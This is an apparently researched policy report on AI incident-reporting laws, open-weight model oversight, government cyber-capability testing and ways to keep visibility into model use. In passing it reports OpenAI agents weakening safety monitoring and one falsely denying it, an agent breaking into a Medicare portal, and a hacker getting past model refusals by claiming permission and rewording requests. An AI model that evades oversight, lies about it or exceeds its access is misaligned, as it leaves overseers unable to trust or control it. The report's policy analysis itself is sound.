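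Neither the Medicare breach nor the banned account in Tumbler Ridge fits these laws well. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal injured nobody and caused no damage on that scale, so OpenAI probably had no duty under that law to report the breach. The EU code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits better, but it is unclear whether that rule covers an unreleased agent and a victim outside Europe. Even if it does, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, not to the Australian government.

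A suitable law would have shortened only part of the delay. If the deadline had run from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Neither would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also gives the company a slight incentive to search less carefully for incidents.

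None of the laws would have required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker when it banned the account. They require reports of harm that has happened or of failures in the developer's control over its model, and a user's threatening conversations are neither.

SB 53 also leaves developers to judge some hard cases. In October, ABC News reported two incidents in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model, outside a test, deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but the company had no satisfying explanation for it. A company could reasonably argue for or against reporting such a case. The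 public couldn't check its decision, because California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

### Open-weight developers, modifiers and hosts

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from reporting incidents under any of these laws. The AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, unless their model poses a systemic risk. It also covers developers outside Europe that offer their models there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A Chinese company that offers a large enough open-weight model in Europe therefore has the same duty to report incidents as OpenAI.

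The developer of a downloaded model would usually have much less to report than OpenAI, which can find an incident in its own logs. The developer has to hear about it from the police, journalists or researchers. The EU code asks signatories to look at such outside sources and to make it easy for users and companies that build on their models to report incidents. This is a sensible way to find harm that has already become visible. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed the code by December 2025, according to Wan and colleagues. These companies still have to obey Article 55, but can propose their own way of doing so.

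The size thresholds also exclude most of the models that are hardest to observe. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. A model with 10 billion weights, roughly the most that many personal computers can run, would therefore reach the EU's threshold only after training on about 170 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen 3 models. California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Small models are less capable, so exempting them is a reasonable way to limit the burden on developers, but incidents involving them fall outside these duties.

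People who modify a model rarely have to report anything either. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who alters a general-purpose model as its new provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model just over the EU threshold, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which only a well-funded company could afford. Removing a model's safeguards can cost only tens of dollars, so someone who does this and publishes the result has no duty under Article 55. SB 53 counts the computing power used for later modifications towards a model's total, but it isn't clear whether a small change to a very large model makes someone a developer under the law.

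Article 55, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a company that only hosts someone else's model to report incidents. This gap is odd because a commercial host of an open-weight model has its customers' account details and usage volumes, while the developer has neither. Partnership on AI wrote more generally that it is hard to establish who should track and disclose what happens after a model's release. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the developer, which makes sense for closed models but works poorly for models that other companies run.

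In the EU, incident reports about open-weight models may also be spread across many authorities. The AI Office will supervise high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and receive reports about them. If OpenAI made recruitment software with its own model, its reports would go to the AI Office. If 20 small firms made such software with the same open-weight model, their reports would generally go to the authorities of the countries where the incidents happened. Someone would have to put these reports together to notice that they all involved the same model.

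SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, so a researcher or victim could report harm from an open-weight model even if the developer didn't know about it. But that person would first have to work out which model was involved.

### Testing by governments

Governments can also study models directly. The UK AI Security Institute has tested both closed and open-weight models, and Australia and the United States have similar bodies. Their tests don't depend on which incidents companies choose to report, but they show only what a model can do, not who is using it.

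The United States has concentrated on getting access to models before release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that the framework is not a licensing system, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

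Thirty days of early access can warn officials about what a model can do and give them some time to protect the systems it might be used against. It can't provide usage data, because the public isn't using the model yet. Early access would be especially valuable for an open-weight model, since the developer can still fix problems before publishing the weights. But the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open-weight models have little reason to volunteer for an American test.

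It is hard to judge whether the framework also covers what happens after a model is released. In early November, the administration was refusing to disclose information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Companies may have agreed to report serious incidents or misuse figures, or the arrangement may end when a model is released. Other governments can't tell which, so they don't know whether the US government has information about American models that they should request.

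## How missing information affects governments' preparedness

Usage data can help a government decide which kinds of AI misuse to prepare for, how soon to act and how far to go. If a developer's records show that criminals have started using its model to write scam messages about pensions, for example, officials can warn pension funds before many savers lose money. If the number of accounts doing this rose from 50 in March to 400 in June, the warning is urgent. If most of the accounts belong to one gang, the police may be able to deal with the problem without new rules.

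Officials who lack records of how AI models are used may act late, because they first learn of a problem when complaints from victims rise. They may also prepare for the wrong threat. OpenAI found that people misused GPT-3 in ways it had not expected, as did Anthropic with its own models during the 2024 American elections, and a government usually has less information than either company. Officials may not prepare at all if they rely on counts of recorded misuse, which can fall while actual misuse rises.

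Too little information can also make governments too strict. Officials who can't tell whether a hundred people or a hundred thousand are misusing a model may restrict it for everyone. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University uses nuclear weapons to show how much extraordinary measures can require. Limiting the spread of these weapons took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The rules were enforceable partly because building a bomb, unlike copying a file of model weights, requires a rare material, enriched uranium.

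### The policymaking runway

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised President Biden on whether to restrict the publication of model weights. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks, using indicators and thresholds for action.

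It also wanted the government to track the time between leading closed models gaining an ability and open-weight models gaining the same one, which NTIA's *Recommendations* call the "policymaking runway". AISI calls it preparation time, because defenders can use it to get ready before the ability becomes available without safeguards. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses "adaptation buffer" for much the same period, but counts it from when experts can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it.

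NTIA expected restrictions on weights to work best before an open-weight model has a given ability, since it may be impossible to remove the ability from circulation afterwards. But people can't use an open-weight model until its developer releases it, so even perfect data on its use would come too late to help decide whether to restrict its release. NTIA similarly warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released the models.

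NTIA's partial answer was to study closed models, because their abilities were a good guide to what open-weight models would be able to do later. Misuse of closed models should likewise be a guide to later misuse of open-weight ones. Until open-weight models catch up, criminals who want a new ability have to get it from a closed model, whose developer may notice them. The developer's findings in those months are probably a government's best preview of what people will do once they can download a similar model. This preview is imperfect because a closed model's safeguards block some uses, and some criminals may prefer to wait for a model that leaves no records.

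NTIA also admitted that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models or respond to them effectively. Since then the government has become much better at measuring what models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, now tests leading Chinese open-weight models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

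The government doesn't seem to have made similar progress in monitoring how people use open-weight models. Even its voluntary framework for testing new models left out open-weight ones at first, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How long the runway is

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models it thought most likely to be the strongest, and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

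The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, each of which called for a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience in cybersecurity | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
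| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack itself. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when new.

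AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. It had previously estimated a gap of six to ten months, based on its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The new range applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, because V4-Pro was further behind on the long attack.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so an attacker's costs might differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.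 The extra attempts would help unless the attack included a step V4-Pro could never get past.

AISI disclosed several limits of the study. The simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had only a small set of such networks, so it treated those results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it had trouble sticking to a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. The study's results apply only to hacking.

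The study also left open whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, apparently has. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models had increased. The stable gap is not very reassuring, because defenders have about as long to prepare as before but must now prepare for more capable attackers.

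Other estimates vary with what they measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer gap for GLM-5.3 on hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability and Amazon's Ergo 177. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gave a range of four to eight months based on other organisations' data. A government that relied on a measure of general ability could therefore misjudge how long it has to prepare for AI-assisted hacking.

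Estimates of how much time governments have to prepare compare models that are already public. The leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so governments might get more time if companies told them about new abilities before release.

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

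One test, ExploitBench, gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scored how far they got in turning each flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The institutes also used The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds some exact scores:

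| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

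The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who can't get around safeguards, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

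Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that this is because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking since Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, general test scores are a poor guide to how dangerous a copied model is.

TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights. Four days is long enough for a government to issue a warning, but too short for many organisations to act on it.

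### Preparation time compared with response time

Whether a government is ready in time depends on how long it takes to notice a threat, decide what to do and carry out the response:

months late = time to notice + time to decide + time to respond − preparation time

A negative result means that the government has time to spare. The clock starts when a closed model first gains the ability.

Software updates are a realistic example. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive it as an update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and only required the victim to visit a web page.

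In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a closed model has just gained the ability to do this with the software that hospitals use, and the government wants hospitals to install updates within two days. An open-weight model gains the same ability six months later. Officials need two months to agree on the policy, and hospitals need three months to change how they install updates. Officials notice the threat after four months if they wait for reports of attacks, but after one month if the closed model's developer sees customers trying such attacks and tells officials. The table shows what happens in this case and two variations.

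| Situation | Preparation time | Time to decide | Time to respond | Notice after 4 months | Notice after 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months late | Just in time |
| Open-weight models take longer to catch up | 12 months | 2 months | 3 months | 3 months to spare | 6 months to spare |
| Hospitals must replace old equipment | 6 months | 2 months | 12 months | 12 months late | 9 months late |

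Only in the original case does usage data determine whether the hospitals are protected in time. If open-weight models take a year to catch up, the hospitals will be protected in time even without the data. If the hospitals have to replace old equipment, they will be late even with the data, but acting three months sooner still helps. It would prevent 60 attacks if attackers were hitting 20 unprotected hospitals a month.

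Officials would have noticed the risk just as early without usage data if an AISI capability test had shown in the first month that the closed model could carry out these attacks. Usage data might still save time at the next stage, because evidence of attempted attacks may persuade officials who don't take a simulation seriously. It could also show that attackers were more interested in pharmacies than hospitals. A government that learned this only after three months of work with hospitals would have to start again.

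In another version of the case, the closed model's safeguards might work so well that nobody tries to misuse it. Its developer would then have no misuse to report, so testing would be the only source of early warning. Attacks would begin only when the open-weight model came out in month six, and if attackers ran it on their own machines, officials might not learn of the misuse until month nine or ten.

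Real response times are much harder to estimate. The Next Web reported an argument that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. In the Medicare breach, most of the delay came before the Australian government knew about the breach, which suggests that noticing a problem can be the slowest stage. But one case can't show how often this happens.

### Warnings from capability tests

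Governments can act on capability tests without usage data. AISI writes that the jump in AI hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Lee's Firefox experiment pointed to a threat that software makers can reduce by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

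Governments have even more reason to rely on tests for biological weapons, because they can't wait for a trend in misuse when a single attack could kill thousands of people. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Toner argues that this kind of evidence is already enough for governments to start preparing.

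Usage records can still help catch an individual who is trying to make a weapon, but if that person runs a capable model on their own hardware, no AI company sees their questions. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that such models have ended detection of this kind of misuse. That goes too far, because the authorities can still watch for purchases of dangerous materials.

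Capability tests are less useful for judging what people will do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach that level. More than a month after its weights came out, Lambert found little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A run of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly stands by the original view but is nervous about it.

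Records of how people used GLM-5.3 would help settle this. The calm first month could mean few attackers were using the model, or that they were using it without anyone noticing. The October disclosures could be the work of attackers or of defenders looking for flaws to fix. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. Public evidence can't show how many people are getting through these later stages with GLM-5.3, or where they get stuck.

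If the developer of a closed model keeps records, it may be able to reconstruct a hacking campaign afterwards, but it won't always spot the campaign in time to warn anyone. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how a young man in Ethiopia used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. The security researchers at OALABS learned this from files on a computer he had broken into and was using for his attacks.

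### Harm compared with existing tools

Even complete usage data could mislead a government if officials counted every harmful use as harm the model had caused. A fraudster who writes 1,000 emails with an open-weight model might have used a closed model or copied a template from a website instead. Kapoor and colleagues argue that governments should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what existing technology makes possible. NTIA took the same approach.

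Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much risk there would be without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

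When they applied these steps in 2024, they found that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open-weight models successfully. They found considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people. Such images existed before, but open-weight models made it much easier for people without special skills to produce them, and victims had few good defences.

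This approach is a useful check on alarm about misuse, but the fourth step depends partly on the missing information. For intimate images, evidence came from the images themselves and the people they harmed. A search for software flaws on a private computer leaves no comparable evidence, so the lack of known cases in 2024 was weak evidence that there were none. Kapoor and colleagues reply, fairly, that a closed model's developer might not recognise misuse either, because looking for flaws is also a normal part of security work.

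The finding about software flaws is also out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not much change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 can now build working attacks from fixes that users have not yet received, which puts both assumptions in doubt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only known kinds of risk. Usage data is one of the few ways to find unknown risks.

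### Building resilience during the delay

Some researchers think governments should worry less about who is using AI models and more about making attacks fail. Toner argues that although training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Within a couple of years, a task that needed a huge computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop. To keep an ability away from terrorists indefinitely, a government would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

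Toner would instead use the delay before an AI ability spreads to strengthen defences. Against hacking, this could mean training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner supports limited efforts to lengthen the delay, including keeping the newest models closed for a while, but warns that the delay may still be too short if AI advances very quickly or if defences are very hard to improve.

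*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case and sorts the possible measures by when they take effect. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to its systems. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which the paper calls avoidance. It can also train staff to recognise such emails, which is defence. If the criminal gets in, false documents on the company's servers can make the stolen information less useful, which is a form of remedy.

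These measures work whether the criminal used a closed model, an open-weight model or none. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware without knowing which model, if any, was used to write it. This is the best argument against relying too heavily on usage data. Open-weight models can also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models tried to break into them.

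A government can't protect everything at once, so it needs information about which threats to prepare for. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies risks, assesses possible responses and implements them, and the first stage depends on this information. Measuring a country's resilience depends on it too. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's ability to cope with shocks from advanced AI, chosen by starting from hypotheses about how those shocks would occur. Usage data could show which hypotheses are wrong. For example, a government that had trained all its hospital staff to spot fraudulent emails would want to know if attackers had switched to exploiting unpatched software.

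Uren goes further, arguing that trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on security. That may be right for ordinary hacking, which no longer needs the best models, but it is less convincing for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare.

### The comparison with drug safety

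Medicine has a longer record of how missing usage data affects decisions. Regulators approve a drug after trials on a limited number of people, then rely on doctors and manufacturers to report suspected side effects once it is on sale. This system works better for some kinds of harm than for others.

Thalidomide, a sedative from the 1950s, caused severe birth defects that were otherwise very rare. Doctors in Germany and Australia noticed the pattern in 1961 without any central record of who had taken it. By contrast, the painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Only clinical trials, and records linking prescriptions to patients' later health, revealed the effect.

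Some kinds of AI misuse are also easier to notice than others. Fake sexual images of real people, like thalidomide's birth defects, are distinctive enough for officials to notice without usage data. AI-written scams are harder to distinguish from other scams, just as heart attacks caused by a drug are hard to distinguish from other heart attacks. To find out whether AI is increasing fraud, officials would need data on who used a model and for what, similar to prescription records.

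The history of Vioxx also shows that good data may not produce a quick decision. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen protected the heart, and kept selling Vioxx until another trial confirmed the danger in 2004.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect. People who take a medicine usually want their doctor to know if it harms them, whereas someone misusing a model harms other people and tries to hide it. Regulators can also order a drug off the market, but nobody can recall published model weights. Self-hosted models are more like illegal drugs, for which governments have no sales records. Governments can make rough estimates of illegal drug use from surveys, hospital admissions and traces in sewage, but a model running on a private computer leaves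 no equivalent of those sewage traces.

### Whether lost visibility has worsened a real decision

No published case seems to show that a government made a worse decision because it could not see how people were using an open-weight model. The argument that this would happen rests on reasoning, comparisons with fields such as medicine, and cases that are only partly similar. For example, the Medicare breach shows that late information delays a government's response, but it involved OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI held the information.

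NTIA's 2024 advice is a closer match, since NTIA said it lacked evidence and recommended leaving model weights unrestricted for the time being. NTIA might have given the same advice with better usage data, because open-weight models were much weaker then and it also valued their benefits for competition, research and privacy.

It is also hard to show that usage data has improved a decision. Anthropic supplied eleven months of data on banned accounts for Verizon's annual report on security breaches, but it isn't clear which defenders changed their plans as a result, or whether any government did.

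The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the problem is small. To establish one, a researcher would have to know how people were really misusing a model, what officials believed at the time, and what they would have done with better information. When people host the model themselves, researchers usually can't find out how it was misused. The servers that ransomware groups left exposed, with thousands of their messages to AI models, are a rare exception. A researcher could compare those messages with government warnings from the same months to see whether officials were preparing for the attacks these groups were carrying out.

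## Ways to keep insight while access stays broad

Companies and governments could recover part of the missing information without restricting access to models. Most proposals rely on a company that still handles the model or its users, whether before the developer publishes the weights, when someone downloads them, or when a customer rents access. Records from these companies could help investigators find a fraud gang that uses a commercial host, but would reveal little about a gang that already has the weights on its own machine.

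### Hosting a model before publishing its weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as a hosted service for a few weeks or months. During that time it receives every request, as the developer of a closed model does. It can look for misuse that nobody expected, improve the safeguards, and report its findings to a government while the developer can still decide not to publish. OpenAI had no such record of requests from its staged release of GPT-2.

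Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, but the 11 days it planned between launching the service and publishing the weights were probably too few to learn how people were using the model. Even though it had all the records, OpenAI took weeks to discover that its own agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

Even with a longer hosted period, the developer would see an unrepresentative sample of uses, because some criminals would wait for the weights. Users also can't freely alter a hosted model, though the developer can offer to train it further on examples they supply. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing for an open release would usually not want to restrict those examples, so that it can see realistic misuse. This makes sense as research, but the developer would knowingly be letting people build harmful versions, so it would have to watch those versions closely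 and be ready to shut them down.

Developers could also release only part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer does some of the model's calculations and the developer's server does the rest, so the developer can at least count requests and cut off a user. Casper and colleagues point out that this slows the model down, because the two computers have to keep exchanging data as it writes, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Developers could instead give users an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted. This is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open-weight models have.

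Hosting a model before releasing its weights is of little use if the developer will publish them whatever it finds. The developer would need to decide beforehand which findings would delay the release, and accept that competitors might not wait. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical documents for 16 prominent open-weight models, though some of the developers may have used it without reporting it.

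### Wider access for verified users

Anthropic and OpenAI let verified security professionals use their closed models for work that the safeguards would otherwise block. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI explains in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced hacking abilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should depend on trust, validation and safeguards.

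Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers as of October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
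| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Applicants to the programme show a government ID, give registration details for their organisation if they have one, and describe their work. They also have to let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can still use zero data retention internally. By default, Anthropic sees no requests from customers who reach Claude through Google's cloud, so these customers have to switch on data sharing. The programme therefore restores some of the information that Anthropic loses when another company hosts its models.

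Anthropic has also made stolen access less useful. API keys for the Defense tier must expire within seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic won't allow them on that tier at all. With a seven-day limit, the hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month would have had to keep finding new ones.

In OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, individuals can apply for the first tier, Blue, but generally only organisations can get the second, Red. Customers may not resell their access or pass it on to their own clients, which makes it easier to tell who is using the model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals in the programme have also needed a login key stored on a physical device since 1 September.

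Companies learn most from these checks about the people least likely to be criminals, but that can still help them find the criminals. In a hypothetical case, 95 defenders and five criminals each use an account to ask for help attacking software. If 80 of the defenders and none of the criminals verify themselves, investigators have only 20 unverified accounts to examine, and a quarter of those belong to criminals.

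A dishonest employee of an approved company could still misuse its access, and some honest researchers won't qualify for the higher tiers. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old to get Red Team access. Anyone the AI companies turn away can use an open-weight model instead, and the companies then learn nothing more about them. Governments don't automatically receive the records of those who are accepted.

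### Identity checks by hosts and cloud companies

Banks have to check who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that run AI models or rent out computing power. The UK AI Security Institute includes customer identity checks among its methods for managing open-weight models, because the checks let developers monitor use and choose who gets access.

A commercial host of an open-weight model would collect its customers' names and keep them with its existing billing records. The police could ask for the names with a legal order. In the invented case of the six fraudsters, the host had only a payment card and a count of requests. A verified name would help the police even after the gang threw the card away, but it wouldn't show what the gang had asked the model to do.

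To recover some of the lost insight into how models are used, governments could also require hosts to scan requests automatically and store only the suspicious ones for a limited time. AWS already does this for OpenAI's closed models, but smaller hosts would have to buy or build similar filters.

Companies that only rent out computers would learn much less from identity checks. They might know that a customer had rented eight specialist chips, but not whether the customer was using them to run a scam or help design a drug. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with hacking. The department doesn't appear to have finalised the rule, which was not designed to reveal how people use existing models.

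Criminals can get around identity checks by using stolen documents or front companies, or by buying access from resellers. Checks would still make each false account more expensive, which matters most to people who need thousands of them.

### Records kept by model libraries

A model library such as Hugging Face can record who downloads a model. Publishers there can require users to log in and share their contact details first, and can approve each request by hand. If someone later discovers a hidden flaw in the model, the publisher can warn the people who downloaded the weights from its page.

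The list soon becomes incomplete because any of those people can upload a copy elsewhere without the same conditions. Developers can also avoid libraries. NTIA notes that Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, which lets users share files directly with one another.

Model libraries could give governments better figures than the public download counts. A library could send a safety institute monthly totals for each model and country, including modified versions and counting each user only once, without naming anyone. The institute would learn which models were spreading, but not how people used them.

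Governments could also order model-hosting platforms to remove restricted weights or offer them only in certain cases, as NTIA suggests in its recommendations. This would slow a model's spread but leave existing copies in use.

### Tracing models and their outputs

Grouping modified versions correctly requires knowing which original each one came from. Uploaders can name the original, but they may omit it or get it wrong. A library could check by comparing the models' weights, one of the model provenance methods that Casper and colleagues describe.

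Comparing two models takes little computing power, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models a day. A model library could start by comparing each upload with a few hundred well-known originals. Current methods work poorly on models made by merging several others and on models trained on another model's answers.

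Watermarks could in principle link a scam email to the model that generated it, even if the scammers ran the model themselves. But Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes to an open-weight model can make current watermarks undetectable. These include compressing the model to fit a smaller computer and training it further, which many lawful users do. Investigators therefore couldn't treat a missing watermark as evidence that a model hadn't generated the email, and they would also have to allow for false matches.

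The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting, which is useful to the police even though criminals can evade it. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of model provenance as a safeguard in the documents for the 16 models they examined, though some developers may have used it without mentioning it there.

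### A quarterly report from a host

Governments could get a broader view by asking hosts for regular totals. Stein and colleagues propose a list of figures to request, with the benefits and drawbacks of each. A report from a host of open-weight models might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Item | April to June | July to September | What a government could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8,000 | 12,000 | How quickly use is growing |
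| Tokens processed | 20 trillion | 40 trillion | The same, by volume |
| Health sector's share of tokens | 4% | 12% | Whether a critical sector depends on the service |
| Share of tokens from abroad | 30% | 45% | Where people are adopting AI |
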